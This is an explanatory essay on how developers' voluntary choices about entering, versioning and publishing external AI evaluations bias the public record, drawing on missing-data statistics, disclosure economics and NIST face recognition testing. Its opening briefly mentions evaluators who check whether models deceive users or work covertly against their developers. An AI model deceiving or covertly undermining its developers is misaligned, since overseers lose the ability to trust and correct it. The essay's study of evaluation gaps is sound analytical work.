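# Selection effects when AI developers choose whether and what to submit for external evaluation

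## What does it mean for developers to choose what gets tested?

External evaluation is the testing or review of an AI system by people who do not work for its developer. An evaluator might measure how often a face recognition program mistakes one person for another, try to get a chatbot to give dangerous instructions, or review a company's own safety tests to judge whether they would catch a model that deceives its users. Customers, insurers and governments want external evaluation because a developer that tests its own product has a stake in the result.

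Developers' participation in external evaluation is mostly voluntary. Anyone can test a product that is already on sale, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public products and public information. Deeper access, such as to an unreleased model or a company's internal records, requires the developer's agreement. Even researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

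When developers choose what gets tested, the systems with published results may differ from the systems that exist. A selection effect is a difference between these two groups caused by how the tested systems came to be tested. It can make a field look safer or more dangerous than it is, even when every published number is correct.

A handful of testers come up again and again:

- NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs the main public tests of face recognition software.
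- CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the unit within NIST that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.
- AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, does similar work for the British government.
- METR, a US nonprofit, evaluates frontier models and the ways developers use them internally.
- Apollo Research tests whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions.
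- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies model behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks chatbots by the votes of users who compare pairs of answers.

CAISI and AISI both do pre-deployment testing, in which they test a model before its developer releases it to the public. Britain and the United States also belong to an international network of nine countries and the European Union, which according to NAAIMES (2026) works on shared methods for measuring advanced AI.

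### The four points of choice

Entry choice is the developer's decision about whether to take part in a test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes third-party assessment as something its member firms do "where appropriate", and the firms judge when that is. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups, among them METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, work inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the arrangement partly because it was voluntary, but complained that it fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

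Version choice is the developer's decision about which model, variant or configuration the tester receives. Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models, according to an investigation by Singh and colleagues cited in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Timing also affects which version gets tested, because a model changes during training. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). But OpenAI reported in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates.

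Terms of access determine how much time the tester has, which tools and information they get, whether the safeguards are on, and who may redact the report. AISI measured the hacking ability of some OpenAI models with the filters against cyberattacks switched off, to see the underlying capability. OpenAI stressed that these conditions did not reflect ordinary deployment. A test with the filters on would instead have measured the product as customers use it.

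Publication choice is any power to decide whether, and in what form, a result becomes public. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI gives Transluce editorial control of its report, but lets OpenAI request redactions and forbids Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce published these terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, but Brundage and colleagues point out that such contracts are usually bespoke and that the public rarely sees them.

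When a developer skips a test or keeps a result private, an attentive reader may notice that the result is missing. It can be harder to notice that a developer submitted a special variant or negotiated unusual conditions, because the resulting score may look ordinary.

### Accurate scores, misleading record

Selection effects are different from faulty measurement. A measurement is faulty when the test gives the wrong value for the system being tested, for example because the questions leaked into the training data or the grader marked correct answers as wrong. Better tests and repeated runs can correct such errors but not a selection effect. If only the strongest systems enter, testing each of them a thousand more times gives a very precise average for those systems, not for all systems.

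A selection effect does not require bad faith, and a reader can consider the possibility of one without proof of what a developer did in private. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) tests whether one model's lead over another in published rankings is larger than hidden selection among variants could produce by itself. If it is not, the paper does not certify the lead, but it also does not claim that anyone did hidden testing. This approach seems right for selection effects in general, because a reader can doubt a conclusion drawn from a record without accusing anyone who contributed to it.

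### Why a result is missing

Statisticians' vocabulary for incomplete records also applies here. In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin asked when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing. The usual scheme that grew out of his work has three categories. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) notes that the term for one of them, "missing completely at random", does not appear in Rubin's paper.

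Data are missing completely at random when every case has the same chance of being missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. Random sampling has the same effect, because the cases left out differ from those included only by chance. If an AI laboratory could afford six tests and drew six systems from a hat, the results for its other systems would be missing completely at random.

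Data are missing at random when, within groups that the analyst can observe, every value is equally likely to be missing. This is a much weaker condition than the name suggests. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) uses the example of blood pressure readings in health records. Doctors measure older and sicker patients more often, so the recorded readings are higher on average than those of the whole population. But if measured and unmeasured patients of the same age and heart health have similar blood pressure, an analyst who knows both can correct the average. The equivalent for AI would be small companies that enter tests less often because they lack staff, regardless of how good their systems are.

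Data are missing not at random when neither condition holds, typically because the missing value itself influenced whether anyone recorded it. In Bhaskaran and Smeeth's example, doctors are more likely to weigh patients they can see are overweight, so recorded body mass index values tend to be higher than the missing ones, even among patients whose other recorded data are identical.

A developer is in much the same position as that doctor. It has tested its own system in-house and has a fair idea of the result before it decides whether to let anyone else test it. That makes "missing not at random" the sensible starting assumption for a voluntary record, though it doesn't prove that developers hide bad results, since cost and secrecy are also reasons not to submit. The record alone can't show whether the assumption is right. Bhaskaran and Smeeth call "missing at random" an untestable assumption,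 because checking it would require the missing values.

Missing data is also usually harder to detect in AI records than in hospital records. A patient without a blood pressure reading still has a row in the database, with a blank in it. A model that its developer never submitted, or a variant that it tried privately and dropped, may have no row at all, in which case nobody outside the developer can count what is missing.

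### Ten systems, six results

Suppose ten AI systems do the same job, and a perfect test would find failure rates of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12, 20 and 39 percent, with a mean of 10 percent. Only the developers of the best six submit their systems for testing, and all six published rates are exactly right. How much the four missing results matter depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Question | All ten systems | Published record |
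|---|---|---|
| Which of two tested systems is better? | The one with the lower rate | Same answer |
| How good is the field on average? | 10 percent failures | 3.5 percent failures |
| How bad is the worst system? | 39 percent failures | 6 percent failures |
| Has the field improved, if all ten entered last time? | No change | Failures down from 10 to 3.5 percent |

The table of results correctly shows which system is better in each of the fifteen pairs formed by the six entrants. A buyer choosing between two entrants is therefore unaffected by the absence of the four systems whose developers stayed out. But the ranking covers only entrants. If the developers of the best two systems had stayed out instead, the system with 3 percent failures would top the table despite being third in the field. Version choice damages rankings more than entry choice does. If the developer of the 4 percent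 system submits a specially tuned variant that fails 1.5 percent of the time, the variant ranks above the systems at 2 and 3 percent, but customers still get the product that fails 4 percent of the time.

**How good the field is.** The error in the average follows from an identity:

published mean − true mean = share of systems missing × (mean of tested systems − mean of untested systems)

Here that is 0.4 × (3.5 − 19.75) = −6.5 percentage points. The reader knows the participants' mean of 3.5, may or may not know the absentees' share of 0.4, and cannot find the absentees' mean of 19.75 in the record. High participation only partly protects against this bias, because a few absentees with extreme results can shift the mean a lot. If nine developers enter and only the one with 39 percent failures stays away, the published mean is still about 6.8 percent instead of 10 percent.

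If the six had been picked at random, the published mean would have averaged 10 over many draws, and any one draw would typically have been off by about 3 points. Only one of the 210 possible draws gives the flattering 3.5.

The middle case, where the data are missing at random, shows what statistical correction can do. Suppose large companies built the five best systems (mean failure rate 3) and small companies built the five worst (mean 17). All the large companies enter, along with two small ones chosen at random. The plain average of the seven results will be about 7 in expectation, which is too low because small companies are underrepresented. An analyst who knows that small companies make up half the field can weight the two groups equally and get 10, again in expectation. But if the two small companies enter because they expect to do well, and have failure rates of 6 and 8, the same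 correction gives 5. The analyst cannot tell from the data that this estimate misses half of the failures.

The published average can still be a reasonable guide to the failure rate users experience. If the six tested systems have 95 percent of all users, spread evenly, and the untested four share the rest, the average user meets a failure rate of about 4.3 percent, which is fairly close to the published 3.5. The published record can therefore be tolerable as a description of what users experience even if it describes the full set of systems poorly, so its adequacy depends on which of these "the field" means.

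Trends across rounds of testing can mislead because developers can join or leave between rounds. If all ten enter the first round and the worst four drop out of the second, the published mean falls by 65 percent even though no system has changed. The field can also seem to get worse as the record becomes more complete. If only the best six enter the first round and the systems at 8 and 12 percent join them in the second, the mean rises from 3.5 to about 5.1 percent.

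Changes in which systems enter can also hide a real change in failure rates. Suppose every system's failure rate rises by half, so the true mean goes from 10 to 15, but only the best four of the six systems from the first round enter the second. The published mean barely moves, from 3.5 to 3.75. A reader who compares only the four systems present in both rounds will see the deterioration, because their mean rose from 2.5 to 3.75. This comparison takes little effort and is worth making with any repeated test, though it gives no information about the systems that left.

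**How bad the worst is.** Selection makes this question the hardest to answer, because the answer depends on a single system. Even if six of the ten systems were chosen at random, the one with the 39 percent failure rate would be left out four times in ten. Weighting the results by group or by number of users doesn't help, because no weight can recover a value that nobody observed. A reader who assumes nothing about the four missing systems can conclude only that the highest failure rate is between 6 and 100 percent. This is also the question that people concerned with safety tend to ask. Brundage and colleagues worry that selective participation will place the burden of scrutiny on responsible developers while leaving the public exposed to "the industry's weakest links", which in the example are the four systems without a result.

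## Does a missing test result mean a bad result?

Economists have studied a version of this question since about 1980, mostly for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. They start from a prediction, called unravelling, that all but the worst sellers will disclose what they know because buyers treat silence as bad news. If the prediction held for AI, voluntary testing would leave little to worry about, because only the worst developers would stay out and everybody would know they were the worst.

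### How silence unravels

In the ten-system example, the best six are tested, and the systems that fail 8, 12, 20 and 39 percent of the time are missing from the record. If readers know these four rates but not which developer has which, they will assume that each silent developer's system fails at the average rate, 19.75 percent. The developers at 8 and 12 percent are better than that, so both gain by publishing their results. The remaining two then average 29.5 percent, so the developer at 20 percent also gains by publishing. That leaves only the system at 39 percent, and readers can work out its failure rate without a test. The record would not stay limited to the six best results, because each developer that publishes raises the failure rate readers assume for those still silent.

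Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, makes the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If the seller promises at least six, they conclude there are exactly six. Buyers take every vague statement at its lowest value, so the seller does best to state the exact number.

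The pressure to disclose does not depend on competition. In Grossman's model, even a monopolist who will never meet the same buyer again discloses everything. By the same logic, a dominant AI developer would be under as much pressure as a newcomer. Vague reassurance would not help, because if a developer reported only that its model scored below some danger threshold, a reader would assume that the score was just below it.

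Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman holds back is as unfavourable as it could be. If the buyer can only take in a few facts, the salesman reports his best few, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the weakest one reported. A reader could apply the same reasoning to an AI launch announcement that gives five scores from twenty comparable tests, and assume that the other fifteen scores were no higher than the lowest one published, but only if the reader knew that the developer had run twenty.

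The prediction rests on demanding assumptions. Disclosure has to be free, and readers have to be able to verify a published result, so that nobody can invent a good one. Everybody has to know that the developer holds a result. Readers have to be suspicious of silence and act on that suspicion. Milgrom's model has another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom sets it aside because a sensible buyer would not ignore precise information, but it seems more plausible for AI safety tests. If customers choose a chatbot for its price and ability, a developer's sales depend little on whether it publishes a good safety result.

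Readers also have to agree on which results are good. They can easily do so for failure rates, but not for tests of dangerous abilities. A high score on a hacking test may impress security firms and alarm a regulator, so when the score is missing, a reader can't be sure whether to assume it was high or low.

### When disclosure has a price

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. As Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of slides for students at Stanford, a firm will then disclose only if its value is at or above a threshold T that satisfies

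T − c = average value of the firms below T

where c is the cost of disclosure. The right-hand side is what outsiders think a silent firm is worth, and the left-hand side is what the firm at the threshold keeps after paying to disclose. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 1 the best, firms below T average T/2, and the threshold is T = 2c.

If disclosure costs 0.1, developers with a quality below 0.2 stay silent. A developer with a quality of 0.15 could raise its standing from 0.10 to 0.15 by publishing, but that gain is smaller than the cost. Readers still correctly infer that silent developers are the worst ones. As the cost rises, better developers also stay silent, and silence becomes weaker evidence of low quality. In this example, the average quality of the silent group equals the cost of disclosure until the cost reaches 0.5. At that point nobody publishes, and a missing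 result carries no information.

External evaluation takes an AI developer staff time, requires work to give testers secure access and may delay a release. These demands are harder for a small company to meet than a large one, so a start-up's absence from a demanding test should count less as evidence of a bad result than the absence of a company that could easily take part.

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, found that the market produces more disclosure than is good for society and that a government would do better to subsidise sales without disclosure, a conclusion that advocates of compulsory testing may not like. The numbers above show how this can happen. When everyone is silent, readers credit each developer with 0.5. If publishing costs 0.1, four developers in five publish and average 0.6, while the silent fifth fall to 0.1, so the overall average is still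 0.5. The developers who published have spent money only to shift esteem from bad developers to good ones.

This probably does not carry over to safety tests. A test that exposes a dangerous flaw can lead a developer to fix the flaw or a customer to avoid the product, and the people who benefit may never have bought the product. Jovanovic advised caution with his results, which seem to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent their goods.

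A more serious complication is that the cost of publishing may depend on the result. Smith notes that critics often object to treating this cost as fixed. If good news about one firm encourages its competitors, the firms with the best news have the most to lose by publishing. Smith reports that Wagenhofer (1990) found equilibria in which firms disclose only moderate values.

For example, suppose publishing doesn't hurt developers with a quality below 0.8 but lowers the payoff of those above it by 0.6, because rivals would learn that a secret technique works. In one equilibrium, the top 20 percent and the bottom 43 percent of developers stay silent, and the rest publish. Readers correctly estimate that the silent developers have an average quality of 0.43. But almost a third of them are in the top 20 percent, and a reader who took silence as proof of poor quality would be badly wrong about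 those developers.

Companies keep quiet to protect secrets even when everyone knows they have the information. Smith's examples include firms that redact contracts they must file with the US securities regulator, and managers on investor calls who refuse to answer questions about amounts, places and dates. An AI laboratory with a strong unreleased model has similar reasons to keep outsiders away from it.

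### When nobody knows whether a result exists

Milgrom pointed out that his own model makes a strong assumption, that the buyer can check a statement like "I have reported everything I know." He suggested letting the amount of data vary in a way the buyer cannot verify, but did not pursue the idea. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not harm their firms' future earnings. One of his answers was that outsiders may not know whether a manager has any information. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the model further.

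The case with evenly spread quality is simple enough to solve by hand. Each developer holds a test result with probability p, whatever its quality, and a developer without a result has no way to prove that it has none. Developers with a result publish it if their quality is at least t. The silent group is then a mixture:

- Developers without a result make up a share 1 − p of the field. Their average quality is 1/2.
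- Developers hiding a result below t make up a share pt. Their average quality is t/2.

The average quality of a silent developer is therefore

[(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

A developer whose quality is exactly t must gain nothing by switching between publishing and silence. If silence paid better, developers slightly above t would stop publishing, and if it paid worse, developers slightly below t would start. So the average above must equal t. Multiplying out gives

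(1 − p)t + pt² = (1 − p)/2 + (p/2)t²

and collecting the terms gives

(p/2)t² + (1 − p)t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

The positive solution is t = √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)). The table gives t for four values of p. The field's true average quality is 0.5 in every case.

| Developers who hold a result | Threshold t | Developers who are silent | Share of silent developers hiding a result | Average published quality |
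|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 95% | 5% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% | 0.62 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% | 0.55 |

A missing result is more suspicious when testing is more common. When half of all developers hold a result, those with bad ones can easily pass for untested. Two in five of the developers with a result hide it, and readers who reason perfectly still rate a silent developer at 0.41, not far below the average for the whole field. When 90 percent hold a result, only about a quarter of them hide it, but they make up most of the silent developers.

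In this model, developers always disclose above-average results, however rare testing is. The disclosure threshold approaches 0.5 as p falls towards zero but never reaches it. An uninformed developer's expected result is the average, so a developer with a better result would not want to appear uninformed.

Readers of AI test records often don't know p, because they can't tell a developer that never ran a test from one that ran it and withheld a bad result. A developer's decision to disclose depends on what readers believe p is, and developers benefit when readers underestimate it. Suppose 90 percent of developers hold a result but readers think only half do. Developers will then hide results below 0.41, and readers will assume that silent developers average 0.41, when their true average is 0.27.

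Publishing a list of tests run, even without scores, would make it much harder to hide bad results this way. In the model, Grossman's argument would again apply to developers known to hold a result, so they would have to publish it, while the others could stay silent without suspicion. In a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye studied a partial version of this remedy, in which each investor has some chance of learning whether a firm has received information. As that chance rises, the threshold for disclosure falls and firms withhold less.

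The right value of p for an AI developer isn't obvious. Nearly every serious developer tests its models in-house, so in one sense p is close to 1. But the model only works for results that outsiders can verify, and they can't always verify in-house results. Smith notes that the uninformed manager can equally stand for one who has information but can't credibly convey it, or who doesn't care about the firm's share price. On that reading, p is the share of developers that could prove their quality and would want to. It is probably well below 1 for a new or expensive test, and should be much higher for an established public test that any developer can enter cheaply.

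In the model, a missing result is evidence that a developer did worse than readers expected of it, not necessarily worse than other developers. Smith shows that when quality follows a bell curve, the chance of disclosure does not depend on how good readers already think the firm is, and the same holds when quality is evenly spread. Suppose one developer's systems always fall between 0.5 and 1, another's always fall between 0 and 0.5, and each has a result half of the time. If the stronger developer is silent, readers should put its quality at about 0.71, which is better than anything the weaker one could publish. A missing result is therefore not enough reason to prefer a rival system that has been tested.

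### When readers are too trusting

The argument so far assumes that readers reason perfectly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people reason this way in a simple laboratory game. One player, the sender, has private information and decides whether to share it. The other, the receiver, must act either way. Both players know that the sender has the information, so the receiver knows that a sender who reports nothing has chosen to withhold it.

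The senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Jin and colleagues also asked players what they believed, and the answers help explain why unravelling failed. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of missing information. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

A small change to the earlier example illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose every developer holds a result and publishing is free, but a share n of readers naively credit a silent developer with the average quality, 0.5. The other readers reason correctly. If a developer cares about its average standing among all readers, the threshold for publishing is n ÷ (1 + n). With no naive readers, the threshold is zero and every developer publishes. With one naive reader in five it is 0.17, and with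 one in two it is 0.33. In the last case, silent developers have an average standing of 0.33, twice their true average quality of 0.17, even though half the readers correctly infer which developers stay silent.

Receivers in the experiment trusted missing results too much when they did not get repeated feedback, which is the detail most relevant to AI. A receiver who repeatedly finds out what was withheld can learn to distrust missing results. Readers of AI test records seldom get that feedback, because results that developers withhold usually stay private. A government tester or a large corporate buyer might learn faster, since it sees many systems and can test some of them itself.

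### Salad dressing and restaurant grades

Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory on most foods, manufacturers could choose whether to print them. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared labels and supermarket sales of salad dressing before and after the change. When labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the higher-fat dressings did not, so a missing label meant that a dressing was higher in fat.

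But unravelling was incomplete. Mathios found that the dressings without labels still varied widely in fat content. The pure theory predicts that the leanest of these would add a label to stand out from the rest, then the next leanest, until only the fattest had no label. When labels became compulsory, the fattest dressings lost a significant share of their sales. Some shoppers had evidently underestimated how much fat these dressings contained.

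Sales could have fallen even if shoppers were not naive. A careful shopper who assumed that an unlabelled dressing had the average fat content of unlabelled dressings would still have been surprised by the worst ones. The fall does show that when buyers can see who has not disclosed, they can identify a group of likely offenders but not the worst of them. Disclosure is also easier for salad dressing than for AI. Measuring fat and printing a label are cheap, whereas an outside test of a frontier model takes weeks of skilled work and can expose trade secrets. If voluntary disclosure was incomplete for dressing, there is little reason to expect it to be complete for AI.

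Officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, routinely inspect and grade restaurants, so nobody can doubt that a result exists. But according to the county's *Restaurant Ratings Tool*, grade cards depend on voluntary participation, and the scheme gives recognition to restaurants that take part. KJZZ reported in *Some Arizona Restaurants With Health Violations Still Stay Open* (2019) that an analysis by the *Arizona Republic* newspaper found thousands of repeat offenders had avoided bad grades because the system was voluntary. In theory, all but the worst restaurants should show their grades, since a card costs next to nothing and the county vouches for the grade. The county also makes detailed inspection reports available, so a determined diner could look up the violations, but it seems that many restaurants expected diners not to bother.

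*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson and colleagues, 2018) found that some restaurants with good hygiene grades, not just those with bad ones, chose not to disclose them. One theoretical explanation is that showing off a modest achievement can make a person look insecure, as when a professor insists on using the title in a voicemail greeting. If most restaurants can get an A, and diners already expect a well-known one to be clean, they learn little from an A in its window, and posting it may make the restaurant look insecure. The theory predicts this kind of nondisclosure when the standard is easy to meet or expectations are already high. When the standard is hard, or has enough grades to separate the excellent from the adequate, the best performers have a reason to disclose.

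The same could happen with AI tests. A leading developer may see no benefit in passing a basic safety test that every competitor also passes, so a missing result would be weak evidence of a bad one. A missing result would be stronger evidence on a difficult test, where the developer could have shown a clear lead.

### Reading a gap in an AI record

A missing AI test result is good evidence of poor quality when the test is cheap and well known, the developer almost certainly has a result or could predict it, and good results attract customers. Past behaviour can help show whether these conditions hold. If a developer published results on a test for three models in a row but not for the fourth, the cost of testing has probably not changed much, and readers know that the developer values the test. The omission is far more suspicious than if the company had never taken part. Outsiders also need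 to know that a product exists to notice that its result is missing. They could notice Amazon's absence from NIST's face recognition tests because Amazon sold such software openly.

Concern for reputation can lead the best performers to stay silent, as with the restaurants, but it can also lead poor performers to disclose. Company managers often disclose bad news, and Smith cites research finding that the standard models cannot explain how often they do so. He suggests that some managers want a reputation for being forthcoming, while others fear lawsuits if they withhold bad news. An AI developer that has published embarrassing results about its own models deserves some benefit of the doubt when a result is missing. A missing report can even be good news, because if the law requires developers to report serious failures and they comply, a year with no reports means that no serious failures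 occurred.

In other cases, the developer did not make the decision. A government might forbid it to share a model, or a customer's contract might require secrecy. The missing result is then no evidence about the model's quality, unless whoever imposed the restriction knew the result and acted because of it. For example, readers need to know who decided to withhold Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and why, before drawing conclusions from the missing result.

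A customer or regulator can often find out more by asking the developer directly. Grossman separates laws that compel disclosure from laws against lying, and his argument needs only laws against lying. A developer can hide a bad result without lying by keeping quiet. Once somebody asks whether it has run the test, it has to admit that a result exists, lie or refuse to answer. Cost is a much less plausible excuse for refusing to answer than for a result missing from a table.

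## What did voluntary face recognition testing leave out?

NIST's face recognition tests meet most of the conditions under which not taking part should count against a developer. Entry is free, the industry knows the tests well, and NIST designs them to help police and other government agencies decide how to use the technology. Yet Amazon and Clearview AI, two of the best-known sellers of face recognition to American police, went years without submitting their software. When outsiders tested it, Amazon's did badly at a related task, while Clearview's ranked near the top.

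### How the tests work

Face recognition software has two main uses. In one-to-one verification, it checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In one-to-many identification, it searches a database for the person in a photograph, as when a detective has a picture of an unknown suspect. NIST runs a separate ongoing test for each. In both, a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a match between photographs of different people. A false negative at a passport gate makes a traveler wait for an officer, while a false positive in a police search can lead to an accusation against an innocent person.

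Developers anywhere in the world can submit compiled software, which NIST can run without seeing how it works. NIST tests it on photographs that the developers do not have. For the one-to-many test in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the main set held 26.6 million police mugshots of 12.3 million people. One of the smaller sets came from the internet, so developers may have trained on some of its pictures, but they did not know which ones NIST had picked.

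*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes how NIST tests submitted software. NIST checks that the software gives the same output as on the developer's own machines, then times it, and only then measures its accuracy in full. A developer may submit once every four months. This limit saves computing time and slows down developers who would otherwise tune their software to the test.

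Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), nobody can enter anonymously, and NIST publishes all results with the organisation's name. A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only until NIST receives its software. After that, it cannot choose whether its results are published. NIST has since renamed the tests, but the procedures for taking part did not change, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, a web page last updated in April 2025.

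The testing also has some smaller gaps, but none lets a developer see a bad score and suppress it. NIST does not post results for software that runs too slowly, though it reserves the right to announce that it received the software. It also stops testing software that keeps crashing. The 2019 rules put only each developer's two newest algorithms on the main results page, so a visitor could miss an older one that performed better.

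Developers still choose whether to enter and which version to submit. Most entrants are prototypes from company laboratories, and the agreement does not require a developer to sell or use the software it submits. Versions from the same developer can perform very differently. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) mentions two algorithms from the Japanese company NEC, one of which prepared images much faster but missed twenty times as many matches. An agency that buys NEC software needs to know whether it is getting one of these algorithms and, if so, which one.

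In 2019 NIST advised buyers to find out whether their installed software was older than the prototypes it had tested, and to ask suppliers whether the latest versions were available. A good NIST score is stronger evidence of what a developer can build than of how well the program a police force installed three years earlier works.

### Who took part

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) covered 127 one-to-many algorithms from 45 developers, although NIST's 2019 report gives 41 developers for the same results. The 2019 report added 76 algorithms that 42 developers submitted in October 2018. According to NIST, seven developers stopped taking part at that time and nine started. The seven were about one in six of the earlier participants, and the participation agreement does not require developers to explain why they leave.

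Departures like these can make a field look better than it is, because the average improves when a weak developer leaves. They mostly don't affect NIST's main claim about progress, which is based on a count of developers whose software beat the most accurate algorithm of late 2013. NIST counted at least 30, and the departure of weak developers would not have raised that number.

NIST also wrote that the entrants made up "a substantial majority of the face recognition industry". That refers to the number of developers. It does not show that most police face recognition searches used an entrant's software, because a single large seller can account for many searches.

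Participation later grew. Neurotechnology, a vendor that takes part, reports in *FRVT 1:N Identification* that the one-to-many test had 341 submissions from 93 providers by March 2023. The trade news site Biometric Update reported in *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* that the one-to-one test had more than 350 algorithms in March 2026.

The tests attract mediocre developers as well as strong ones. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* compares the best and median developers in the results of October 2026. On photographs taken at border crossings, the best developer's software failed to match 0.28 percent of genuine pairs and the median developer's failed on 4.7 percent. When one of the photographs came from an unattended kiosk, the rates were 3.3 and 13.2 percent. Iris ID entered for the first time in 2026 and ranked no higher than 112th in any category.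 Evidently many companies would rather have a mediocre result under their name than none, presumably because their customers ask for test results. This is roughly what the theory of unravelling predicts for a cheap and well-known test.

A newcomer can also outperform almost every developer already in the record. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) calls TrueSight Laboratories a "mystery American developer". In September 2026, TrueSight rose sharply in the one-to-many rankings, soon after a strong debut in the one-to-one test.

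In the one-to-many test, NIST itself keeps out the weakest software. Since at least 2019, developers have had to show high accuracy at one-to-one matching to enter. In October 2026 NIST set a new minimum for entrants, as Singal (2026) reported in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. This screening makes the average one-to-many result better than it would be if all developers could enter. But it misleads readers less than voluntary absences would, because the rule is public and readers can look up the weaker developers in the one-to-one results.

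### The 2019 study of race, age and sex

In December 2019 NIST published a study of whether face recognition works equally well for different groups of people. NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. The photographs were mugshots and pictures from visa applications, applications for immigration benefits, and border crossings. For each algorithm, NIST compared error rates by sex, age, and race or country of birth.

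False positive rates differed most between groups, often by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In one-to-one matching, false positives were most common for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common for Eastern Europeans, but algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asians. In one-to-many searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, African American women had higher rates of false positives, according to Gary Price's summary, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*.

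False negatives and false positives have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false negatives depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting can hide the features of a dark-skinned person, and a fixed camera can catch a very tall person at a bad angle. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, and one possible cause is that a developer trained its software on too few faces from a group. A police force can therefore reduce false negatives by taking better photographs, but it depends much more on the developer to reduce false positives.

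Algorithms differed widely, and the fairest were also among the most accurate. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the Security Industry Association, a trade group, points out that NIST found six suppliers of one-to-many software with no detectable demographic difference in false positives. It argues from this that bias is not inherent in the technology, which seems right. But the finding does not show that a company that did not enter has a fair algorithm. The entrants' demographic differences ranged from undetectable to very large, so their average is a poor guide to any particular system that was not submitted. Demographic disparities were still present in the one-to-one results of September 2026, according to Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*.

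### Why Amazon stayed out

Amazon launched Rekognition in 2016 as a cloud service. Customers send images to Amazon's computers and receive results over the internet. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was an early police customer and used the service to search a database of mugshots. Rekognition was not in the NIST tests of 2018 and 2019, including the demographic study.

Amazon gave a technical reason for leaving Rekognition out of the testing. In January 2019 Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, wrote that nobody could download Rekognition to test it elsewhere, and that testing its components separately would not reproduce how customers use it.

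NIST's rules partly support this. Software in the test may not contact any server, and if it tries to, NIST stops all the developer's tests and deletes the developer's reports. Amazon therefore could not have entered Rekognition as the cloud service it sold. But Grother and colleagues expected developers to be able to separate their core recognition code from the product around it, and Microsoft, which also sold face recognition through its cloud, did so. One of Microsoft's algorithms had the lowest miss rate in NIST's 2019 report, with 58 misses in 154,549 searches.

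Amazon's critics could therefore fairly reply that a company of its size could easily have afforded the engineering needed to overcome the technical obstacle. A stripped-down algorithm might indeed behave differently from the full service, as Amazon argued, but the same was true of every prototype in the test.

Competitors also had a reason to point out which vendors had not submitted software. In 2020 Rank One, an American face recognition company, said that several prominent vendors had not submitted software for one-to-one testing in three or more years and that buyers should avoid them, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*. Unravelling depends on this kind of scepticism about vendors that don't submit, but here it came from a company that stood to gain from it.

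In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year. It extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021. Police had used the service for several years before the suspension, although it had no NIST result.

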